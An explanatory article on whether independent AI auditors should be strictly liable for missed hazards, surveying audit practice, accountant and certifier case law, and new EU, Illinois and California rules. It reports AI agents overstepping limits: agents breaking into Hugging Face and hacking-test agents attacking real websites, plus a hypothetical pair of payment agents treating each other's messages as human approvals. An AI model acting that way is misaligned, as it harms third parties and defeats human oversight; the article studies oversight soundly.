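# Strict liability for independent AI auditors, and whether audits can detect novel risks

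## AI audits, and what it means for an auditor to be liable

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by a body independent of that company. The auditor compares its findings with a standard or a claim and reports a conclusion. Based on that conclusion, a hospital may buy the software, an insurer may cover it, or a regulator may allow its sale. Accountants have long done similar work on company accounts, and private inspectors on children's toys. Auditing of the most advanced AI systems is only a few years old, and nobody has settled who should pay when a system passes its audit and then causes harm.

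When an AI system causes harm, the developer is the obvious party to pay. Whether the auditor should pay too depends largely on the rule of liability. Under negligence, an auditor pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Supporters of strict liability expect it to make auditors examine systems more thoroughly and approve them less readily. The main objection is that no auditor can reliably test for a hazard nobody has encountered before, so careful auditors would pay for harm from hazards they had no means of finding.

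### How an audit proceeds

An audit usually starts with a contract between the auditor and the company it audits, and the company usually pays. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline payment. The nonprofit METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no pay for its risk assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. An auditor that refuses a fee still depends on the company to invite it back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

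The parties then agree on the scope, which can be narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of only the tests OpenAI runs on its trained models for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research, another safety laboratory, agreed to check four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms. An auditor that checks one claim gives no opinion on the others, but readers of the report may not notice. Lawyers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what the auditor undertook to check. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes this gap for accountants. The public may expect them to detect every error in a company's books,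 although neither their contract nor their investigative powers support that.

Access varies even more than scope. An auditor may see only the product on public sale, or may also receive unreleased models, versions with the safety restrictions removed, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has given each of these to some testers. Six METR employees have hardware, office space and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. By contrast, Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents (systems that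 carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

With that access, the auditor runs tests, reads records and interviews staff, but the developer sometimes runs the decisive test. OpenAI planned to release its gpt-oss model for anyone to modify, and wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them in-house and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. Assessors in that position depend on the developer's figures.

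An audit's conclusion deserves less confidence the more the auditor took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and at the highest, it could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the top two as not yet feasible. They also warn that a conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

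An audit ends with a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to set out the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, with a full version for the board, and sometimes the regulator, and a redacted one for everyone else. The audited company often has a say in what the redacted version contains. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings but keeps the right to make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The people who rely on the report include customers, investors, insurers and policymakers, most of whom the auditor will never meet. A business may later cite the audit as proof that it acted carefully in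 adopting the system.

### Auditors, evaluators, certifiers and government testers

Researchers define "third-party" auditing differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the convention of older audit fields, in which a first-party audit is done by a company on its own products, a second-party audit by a customer or other contractual partner, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent body. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) reserves "third-party auditor" for researchers who examine a system without the company's consent, and calls the hired outsider an "external auditor". The older convention is more useful for questions of liability because it covers the body that reports a conclusion for others to rely on.

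An evaluator tests what a model can or tends to do, and may not judge compliance. METR acts as an evaluator when it measures a model's ability to work autonomously, and comes closer to auditing when it reviews a developer's own risk report. A certifier issues a formal approval. Langenbucher contrasts ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a company, with SOC 2, an American accountants' standard first written for cloud services. An accredited auditor can certify a company under ISO 42001, whereas a SOC 2 examination ends in an attestation. In the European Union, member states designate certifiers called notified bodies to assess whether products conform to the rules, and the EU's AI Act gives these bodies a role in checking some AI systems. A certifier whose refusal can keep a product off the market is a gatekeeper, a private party that can stop wrongdoing by withholding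 its approval.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have also tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Legal claims against such bodies follow separate rules, which often include immunities. The debate over auditor liability is mostly about private firms and nonprofits.

Audits of any of these types can check compliance or search for danger. A compliance audit works from a list of requirements, such as whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires and restricted access to the model as it claimed. Raji and colleagues treat this comparison of conduct with stated expectations as the core of auditing. A search for danger has no such list. METR's planned work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) is of this kind, because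 METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Even if an auditor makes no mistakes in a compliance audit, the system can still do harm if the standard omits the hazard. A faultless search for danger is much harder to define, so it is also harder to determine when an auditor has fallen short of one.

### Negligence and strict liability in one invented audit

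A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them from a certain kind of loss. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably competent member of the trade would have done. The third is that the breach caused the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote a consequence of it. The fourth is that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. Strict liability removes the need to prove breach, but the other three requirements remain in some form.

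Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that orders stock and pays invoices for businesses. The developer pays an auditor $500,000 to check one claim, that the agent never sends money without a human's approval. The auditor has four weeks with the model and its logs. It runs 3,000 trial sessions, finds no unapproved payment, and reports that the evidence supports the claim. A wholesaler reads the report and buys the agent. Eight months later, the wholesaler's agent is dealing with a supplier's copy of the same agent. The two copies start to accept each other's messages as human approvals, and the wholesaler loses $20 million. The flaw was present during the audit, but no auditor at the time tested such agents in pairs.

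Under negligence the wholesaler probably recovers nothing from the auditor, because a competent auditor would have done the same work and missed the same flaw. It can still try the developer. Under strict liability the auditor may owe the full $20 million, forty times its fee, for an audit in which nobody can point to a mistake. Changing one fact at a time shows where the two rules part:

| Fact changed | Negligence | Strict liability |
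|---|---|---|
| None: no auditor tests agents in pairs | Auditor pays nothing | Auditor pays |
| Competing auditors routinely test pairs, and this one does not | Auditor pays, if the test would probably have exposed the flaw and averted the loss | Auditor pays |
| The logs already show a false approval, and the auditor skips them | Auditor pays, if a warning would have averted the loss | Auditor pays |
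| No auditor tests pairs, and the wholesaler would have bought the agent without any audit | Auditor pays nothing | Depends on what the rule counts as causing the loss |

An auditor that neither built nor ran an AI agent contributes to a loss only by having approved the agent. In a negligence case, the court asks what would have happened after a careful audit. Under strict liability, if a careful audit would also have missed the flaw, the court has to ask instead what would have happened if the auditor had withheld approval. If the law forbids selling the agent without approval, the agent would have stayed off the market, so the approval is a cause of every loss the agent later produces. But if the audit is voluntary, the injured party would have to show that somebody relied on it. The same strict-liability rule would therefore expose an auditor whose approval is legally required to far more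 claims than a voluntary auditor.

Who sues also matters. The developer is the auditor's client, and their contract may limit any claim to, say, the $500,000 fee. The developer may also prefer not to sue, particularly if its own conduct would come out in court. The wholesaler is not a party to the contract and never agreed to the limit. Langenbucher explains that the classical economic case for strict liability rests on claims by third parties, because the auditor cannot limit those claims by contract and third parties are more willing to sue.

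Liability to strangers could also extend to many people. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case about a firm of accountants, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The wholesaler read the audit report, but a haulage firm that goes bankrupt because the wholesaler can no longer pay it may never have heard of the audit. A legislature that adopts strict liability still has to decide whether that firm may sue, and whether to cap the auditor's total liability, as some proposals for financial gatekeepers would.

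### False reports, missed hazards and harmful tests

An auditor can fail by reporting falsely. The auditor of the purchasing agent might claim it ran 3,000 sessions when it ran 300, or leave out an unapproved payment to please its client. Hardly anyone argues that an auditor should escape liability for a false report like this. It knew the truth, so the novelty of the hazard is no excuse, and the law of fraud and misrepresentation already covers knowingly misleading others.

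An auditor's own test can also do harm. If the auditor mistakenly connects an AI purchasing agent to a real bank account, the agent may send real money during the test. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked the websites of real businesses and governments. Such tests can harm people who have never read an audit report. These people are in a similar position to those who live near a quarry, and American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting. The auditor can also isolate a dangerous test from the internet or decline to run it, so it has a weaker objection that it is being made to pay for something beyond its control.

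Most of the dispute concerns the remaining case, in which the auditor tells the truth and harms nobody with its tests, but misses a hazard. It may miss the hazard because it was careless, because the audit's scope was narrow, because the company withheld records, or because no adequate method exists. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how these causes can overlap. The researchers had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, also acknowledged lacking good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. A court would struggle to decide what reasonable care required of the researchers. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what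 evaluators working inside AI companies should see or how they should report it.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for independent verification organizations, which are AI auditors with a special government credential, and another creating a registry of evaluators. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators with full editorial control and no significant other business with the companies they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October and noted that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence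 had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Critics found the terms much narrower than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. The same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

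## What auditors and certifiers are liable for under present law

The new AI statutes contain almost nothing about an auditor's own liability. If someone sued an AI auditor today over a system it had passed, the judge would have to reason from older cases about accountants, medical-device certifiers and ship inspectors. In most of those cases the injured party had to prove negligence. Many lost because the court held that the defendant owed them no duty of care, before considering whether it had been careless.

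### Accountants and the people who read their reports

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, had a net worth of just over $1 million. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders but not knowing which ones. Stern was insolvent. Its staff had invented more than $700,000 of sales, and the invoices behind that figure lacked the usual shipping and order numbers, which Touche would have noticed if it had looked at the invoices. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money after seeing the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

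A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence, but New York's highest court rejected the award in 1931. The court held that Touche owed a duty of care to Stern, which had hired it, but not to Ultramares, a lender it had never dealt with. Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability comes from this decision. He still allowed lenders to sue for fraud, and he thought a jury could infer fraud from an audit so poor that the accountants had no real basis for believing the balance sheet they certified. An AI auditor that signed a report after barely examining the model would run the same risk.

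Other American courts have let more people sue. Take the auditor of the AI purchasing agent described earlier, and suppose it carelessly skipped logs that showed a false approval. Whether the wholesaler that read the report could recover its $20 million would depend on the state:

| Rule | Who may sue over a careless report | The wholesaler's position |
|---|---|---|
| New York, as its highest court restated the rule in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985) | Someone the auditor knew would rely on the report for a particular purpose, if the auditor also did something that showed it knew | Loses, unless the auditor had dealings with it |
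| *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, section 552, which many states follow | A member of a limited group to whom the auditor knew its client would give the report, for that kind of transaction | Has a good case if the auditor knew the developer would hand the report to prospective buyers |
| California, since *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) | The same limited group, but only for careless false statements in the report; otherwise the client alone | Has a case if the report contains a false statement |
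| New Jersey, from *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983) until a 1995 statute narrowed the rule | Anyone who foreseeably received the report from the client and relied on it for a proper business purpose | Has a good case |

California's rule is especially important for AI because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. It comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. The accounting firm Arthur Young had certified accounts showing a small profit for 1982, but an expert witness for Osborne's investors calculated that the company had lost more than $3 million. A jury awarded the investors $4.3 million for negligence, and the California Supreme Court reversed the award. The majority reasoned that the client controls its own books, that the auditor plays a secondary part, and that experienced investors can make their own inquiries.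 It also doubted that wider liability would produce better audits. The reasoning about the client's control applies at least as strongly to AI, since a developer controls what an auditor sees of its model. The reasoning about investors' inquiries applies poorly, because a wholesaler has no practical way to inspect an advanced AI system.

After two later scandals, legislators mainly tightened supervision of auditors rather than making them liable to investors without proof of fault. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors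 from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Investors who sue an auditor for securities fraud still have to prove that it knew of the deception or was reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers errors in documents for public share offerings, is stricter, but auditors can avoid liability under it by proving that they investigated reasonably.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank in Singapore directly to confirm the money was there. Germany responded with a 2021 law that, for audits of listed companies, raised the cap on auditors' liability for ordinary negligence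 from €4 million to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. However, an auditor owes that compensation to the company it audited. An investor who sues the auditor directly generally has to show intentional harm contrary to good morals, which German courts sometimes infer from recklessness.

Accountants are liable when they are at fault, usually only to a narrow group. Regulators can also punish an auditor without any investor having to prove a loss. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and insurers.

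### The PIP breast implants

A faulty medical device can injure people who have probably never heard of its certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. EU law allowed the implants on the market only with a CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. For implants of this kind, a certifier known as a notified body had to check the manufacturer first, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do this.

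TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures by which the company designed, made and checked its products. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. They never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010 French authorities discovered the industrial silicone, and PIP went into liquidation. Its insurer, Allianz, covered only women operated on in France, and the Court of Justice of the European Union refused in 2020 to strike down that limit. For many injured women, the certifier was the only solvent party they could sue.

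One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. According to Langenbucher, Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland should have made random, unannounced visits, and that simply looking at delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the Medical Devices Directive required of a notified body.

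The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body that had evidence that a device might not comply had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that a notified body's role in the certification procedure was meant to protect patients. It left to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed in that role. National courts had to treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and could not make them practically impossible.

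As Langenbucher points out, German and French courts reached opposite conclusions about the same conduct by the same company under the same directive. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, holding that TÜV Rheinland could rely on PIP's documents and, since nothing had pointed to a problem, had no duty to search for one. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The French rulings opened the way to compensation for thousands of women.

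The German position shifted in 2020. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed that patients had no claim under the contract between manufacturer and certifier, but accepted that they might have one in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract), depending on the facts. A German patient could therefore win if she proved that the certifier had ignored a warning sign.

The PIP case involved a known hazard. Chemists could tell industrial silicone from medical silicone, and invoices would have shown what PIP was buying. The courts were deciding how suspicious a certifier must be of its own client, and judges disagreed even about that. An AI auditor that relies on a developer's test results is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was when it relied on PIP's paperwork. Under the EU court's reasoning, the auditor might have no duty to investigate those results until something in them looked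 wrong.

The EU responded to the problem by tightening its supervision of notified bodies in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires these bodies to make unannounced inspections at least once every five years. This requirement also makes negligence claims easier to prove, because a certifier that skips a compulsory inspection has clearly done less than it should.

### A ship and a pair of shoes

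An English case shows that a certifier can escape liability even when everyone accepts that its carelessness destroyed someone's property. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying metals from South America, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a Japanese classification society, came aboard. Classification societies inspect ships and certify them as fit to sail, and a ship without a certificate can hardly get insurance or cargo. The surveyor first recommended permanent repairs, then agreed to temporary ones after the owners objected to the cost. The ship sailed, the welds failed and it sank within days.

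The cargo was worth about $6.2 million. International rules capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from it and sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but held by four votes to one that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn gave three main reasons. A duty would disturb the settled division of risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who insure against such losses. It would also make shipping more expensive by adding another layer of insurance and litigation. Finally, classification societies are independent, non-profit bodies that exist to promote safety at sea, and the threat of lawsuits might make them reluctant to survey the ships that most need it.

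The last of those reasons could help a nonprofit evaluator such as METR in an English court. The first is harder to apply to AI. Shipping has had international rules on who bears which loss since the 1920s, and cargo owners can read them before they buy insurance. Nobody has agreed a comparable division between AI developers, their customers and the people an AI agent may harm. Lord Lloyd dissented. The surveyor had come aboard and effectively decided whether the ship would sail, and Lord Lloyd thought this was an ordinary case of a careless act causing physical damage.

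In the California case *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeal court considered whether a company that endorsed a product could be strictly liable for its defects. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her kitchen floor and injured herself. The shoes carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and the magazine's publisher, Hearst, told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl and that Hearst had tested them badly or not at all. The court rejected strict liability but allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation, even though she had bought nothing from Hearst. It held that Hearst owed shoppers a duty of care because it had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit.

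The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable, however. Even when a design is sound, a manufacturing error can make one pair defective, and Hearst had endorsed the brand in general without making or supplying any particular pair. The judges left liability for such defects with those who made and sold the shoes. Their reasoning fits software less well, because copies of an AI model are identical and a flaw in the version the auditor tested is present in every copy of that version. Such a flaw is more like a slippery design, which a test of any one pair could have revealed. But developers often change a model after its audit, and an auditor could fairly use *Hanberry* to resist liability for a flaw introduced by a later update.

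Physical injury improves a claimant's chances in American courts. Cardozo and the California Supreme Court were writing about financial losses, to lenders and investors respectively. A patient harmed by an AI system that an auditor had carelessly approved would have a stronger argument than the wholesaler that lost $20 million, at least if the patient or the hospital had relied on the approval. Neither the patient nor the wholesaler has an established way to recover damages from an auditor that took reasonable care.

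### Insurance under the EU's AI Act

EU legislators built the AI Act on the model they had used for medical devices. Articles 28 to 31 govern how member states choose and supervise notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name) and of the provider's competitors. Its staff may not have helped to design or market the systems they assess, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgment. Many providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves instead of using a notified body.

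Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to take out appropriate liability insurance for their assessments, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. Langenbucher thinks it unlikely that anyone injured by a certified system can claim on this insurance. The article does not specify to whom the notified body might be liable, and the Act gives injured people no right to sue for damages. Under EU law, their claims go through the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software but imposes liability on manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain. A certifier does not manufacture the system, so the directive does not make it liable. On this reading, the insurance mainly protects the provider, which might sue its notified body for, say, a botched assessment that kept a product off the market.

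The same uncertainty arose over the insurance that TÜV Rheinland had to carry in the PIP case. Liability insurance pays out only if the insured party is liable, and requiring insurance does not by itself create liability. If a national court held a notified body liable to an injured patient, the policy might well cover the award, subject to its terms. Article 31(9) therefore helps third parties most in countries whose courts already allow such claims, which after PIP makes France more promising than Germany.

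The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in October 2025. Even that proposal would not have covered certifiers, according to Langenbucher. She also explains that whom an injured party can sue may depend on the certifier's legal role. A German TÜV company exercises public authority when it inspects cars for roadworthiness, so the injured party sues the state. When the same company certifies a product as a notified body, the injured party cannot sue the state because the company is acting as a private contractor.

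### Illinois requires an audit and penalises only developers

Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits for developers of the most advanced AI models when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

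The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

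The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No state body licenses or approves the auditor, so the developer is the first to judge whether its chosen firm qualifies. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

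The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. The main requirement is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

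This is a compliance audit, so it need not cover a hazard that the developer's framework omits. If that hazard was unforeseeable, it also falls outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. An injured person suing the auditor would have to argue that it wrongly reported compliance and that an accurate report would have averted the harm. The second point is difficult to argue because the Act does not make a favourable report a condition of releasing a model, although an unfavourable one can expose the developer to penalties and embarrassment.

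The Act has no clause on auditors' liability, so it neither penalizes them for bad audits nor grants them immunity. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to developers and does not mention auditors. The Act gives private individuals no new right to sue over violations, but section 30 preserves their rights and remedies under existing law. A claim against an Illinois auditor would therefore rest on ordinary tort and contract law.

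The published report might strengthen such a claim. An auditor working under the Act knows that its report will appear on the developer's website, so it can expect customers to read it. Under section 552 of the *Restatement*, someone with a public duty to supply information may be liable to the class of people the duty is meant to protect. A claimant could argue that the Act creates such a duty, although it places the duty to publish on the developer. The auditor could reply that the legislature wanted to inform regulators and the public, not to guarantee anyone's purchases.

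### California's move away from immunity

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Developers would have received civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application that one of these organizations had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The bill would have taken away injured people's claims against the developer without giving them a claim against the certifier.

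One sanction in that early bill required no proof of fault. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. A careful certifier could have lost its business over a hazard that no test would have found. Revocation would not have compensated victims, so it was not strict liability in the legal sense, but it would have given certifiers a similar reason to refuse doubtful systems.

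Legislators rewrote the bill over the following year. By January 2026 it proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the bill's sponsor as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had the commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. Legislators dropped the commission too before Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026. Under that law, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, designates the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

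The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has neither the immunity nor the sanction for significant harm, and it does not require any company to hire an IVO. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds it must consider include failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that calls the IVO's competence into question. A missed hazard might count as such conduct if it revealed incompetence, but harm alone is not a listed ground.

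Two provisions deal with lawsuits. Under the first, the new law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard" under it. This wording is broad enough to cover auditors as well as developers, but a claimant can still use the same failure as evidence of negligence. The second applies when a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI allegedly caused harm, and it makes an audit that followed the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. That description fits a developer or a business user much better than an auditor. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The law thus replaces the original immunity with evidence a defendant can use, and it has no equivalent provision for an auditor sued over its own work.

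AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates a larger group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, played a material role at the client in the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

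An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to put things right, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. AB 1405 has no provision on damages, either to create a claim against the auditor or to bar one. Several of its duties would matter in a negligence case all the same:

- The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A claimant could point to a neglected standard as proof of carelessness. Where no standard exists, as with a new kind of hazard, the auditor has a ready answer.
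- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. An auditor that states these plainly is harder to accuse of misrepresentation, and one that hides them is easier to accuse.
- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, so a claimant who sues long after an audit may still be able to find out what the auditor did.

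On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward the timetable. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked state officials and outside experts to study whether California should place auditors inside AI laboratories and require independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and risk reports, but it did not impose either measure.

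Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the recommendations the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state might also assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Neither account mentions a rule on compensation when a licensed auditor misses a hazard.

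From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on these proposals. If a bill made audits compulsory without addressing the auditor's liability, California judges would have to rely on *Bily*, a case about a company's accounts, for financial losses and on *Hanberry*, a case about a voluntary seal, for injuries. They would also have to decide how those cases apply to an auditor that the state had licensed, and perhaps chosen.

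## The case for making auditors strictly liable

Hardly anyone has proposed that an AI auditor should pay for harm it took reasonable care to avoid. Langenbucher wrote in May 2026 that strict liability "has rarely been advanced as a proposal" for AI gatekeepers, even in a modified form. Most of the debate has been about who may act as auditors and how the state should supervise them. The arguments for strict liability come mainly from scholars of financial markets, who had accountants, investment banks and credit rating agencies in mind.

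### Who has proposed what

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, raised a related question when it reviewed ways of holding AI companies to account. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) asks whether auditors should answer for faulty audits to the public as well as to their clients, as "public fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to put another person's interests before their own. An auditor with such a duty to the public could not defeat a stranger's claim by arguing, as Touche did in 1931, that it owed a duty only to its client. But the question concerns "faulty" audits, so even answering yes would not necessarily make a careful auditor liable. NTIA did not answer the question and considered AI liability largely beyond the scope of its report.

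In a comment to NTIA, The Future Society opposed placing "absolute liability" on third-party auditors. It said this "would erroneously presuppose their capability to audit for novel risks" and preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share liability.

Others who discuss auditors' liability have mostly wanted to limit it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes a hypothetical auditor that takes due care and gives a clean opinion on the AI in a self-driving car, which then causes an accident. It warns that very few people would conduct audits if the responsibility were too heavy, and suggests exemptions or insurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would refuse to audit the riskiest systems, and think regulators should perhaps give auditors a safe harbour in some cases. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) calls for governments and civil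 society to hold auditors accountable but does not propose a liability rule.

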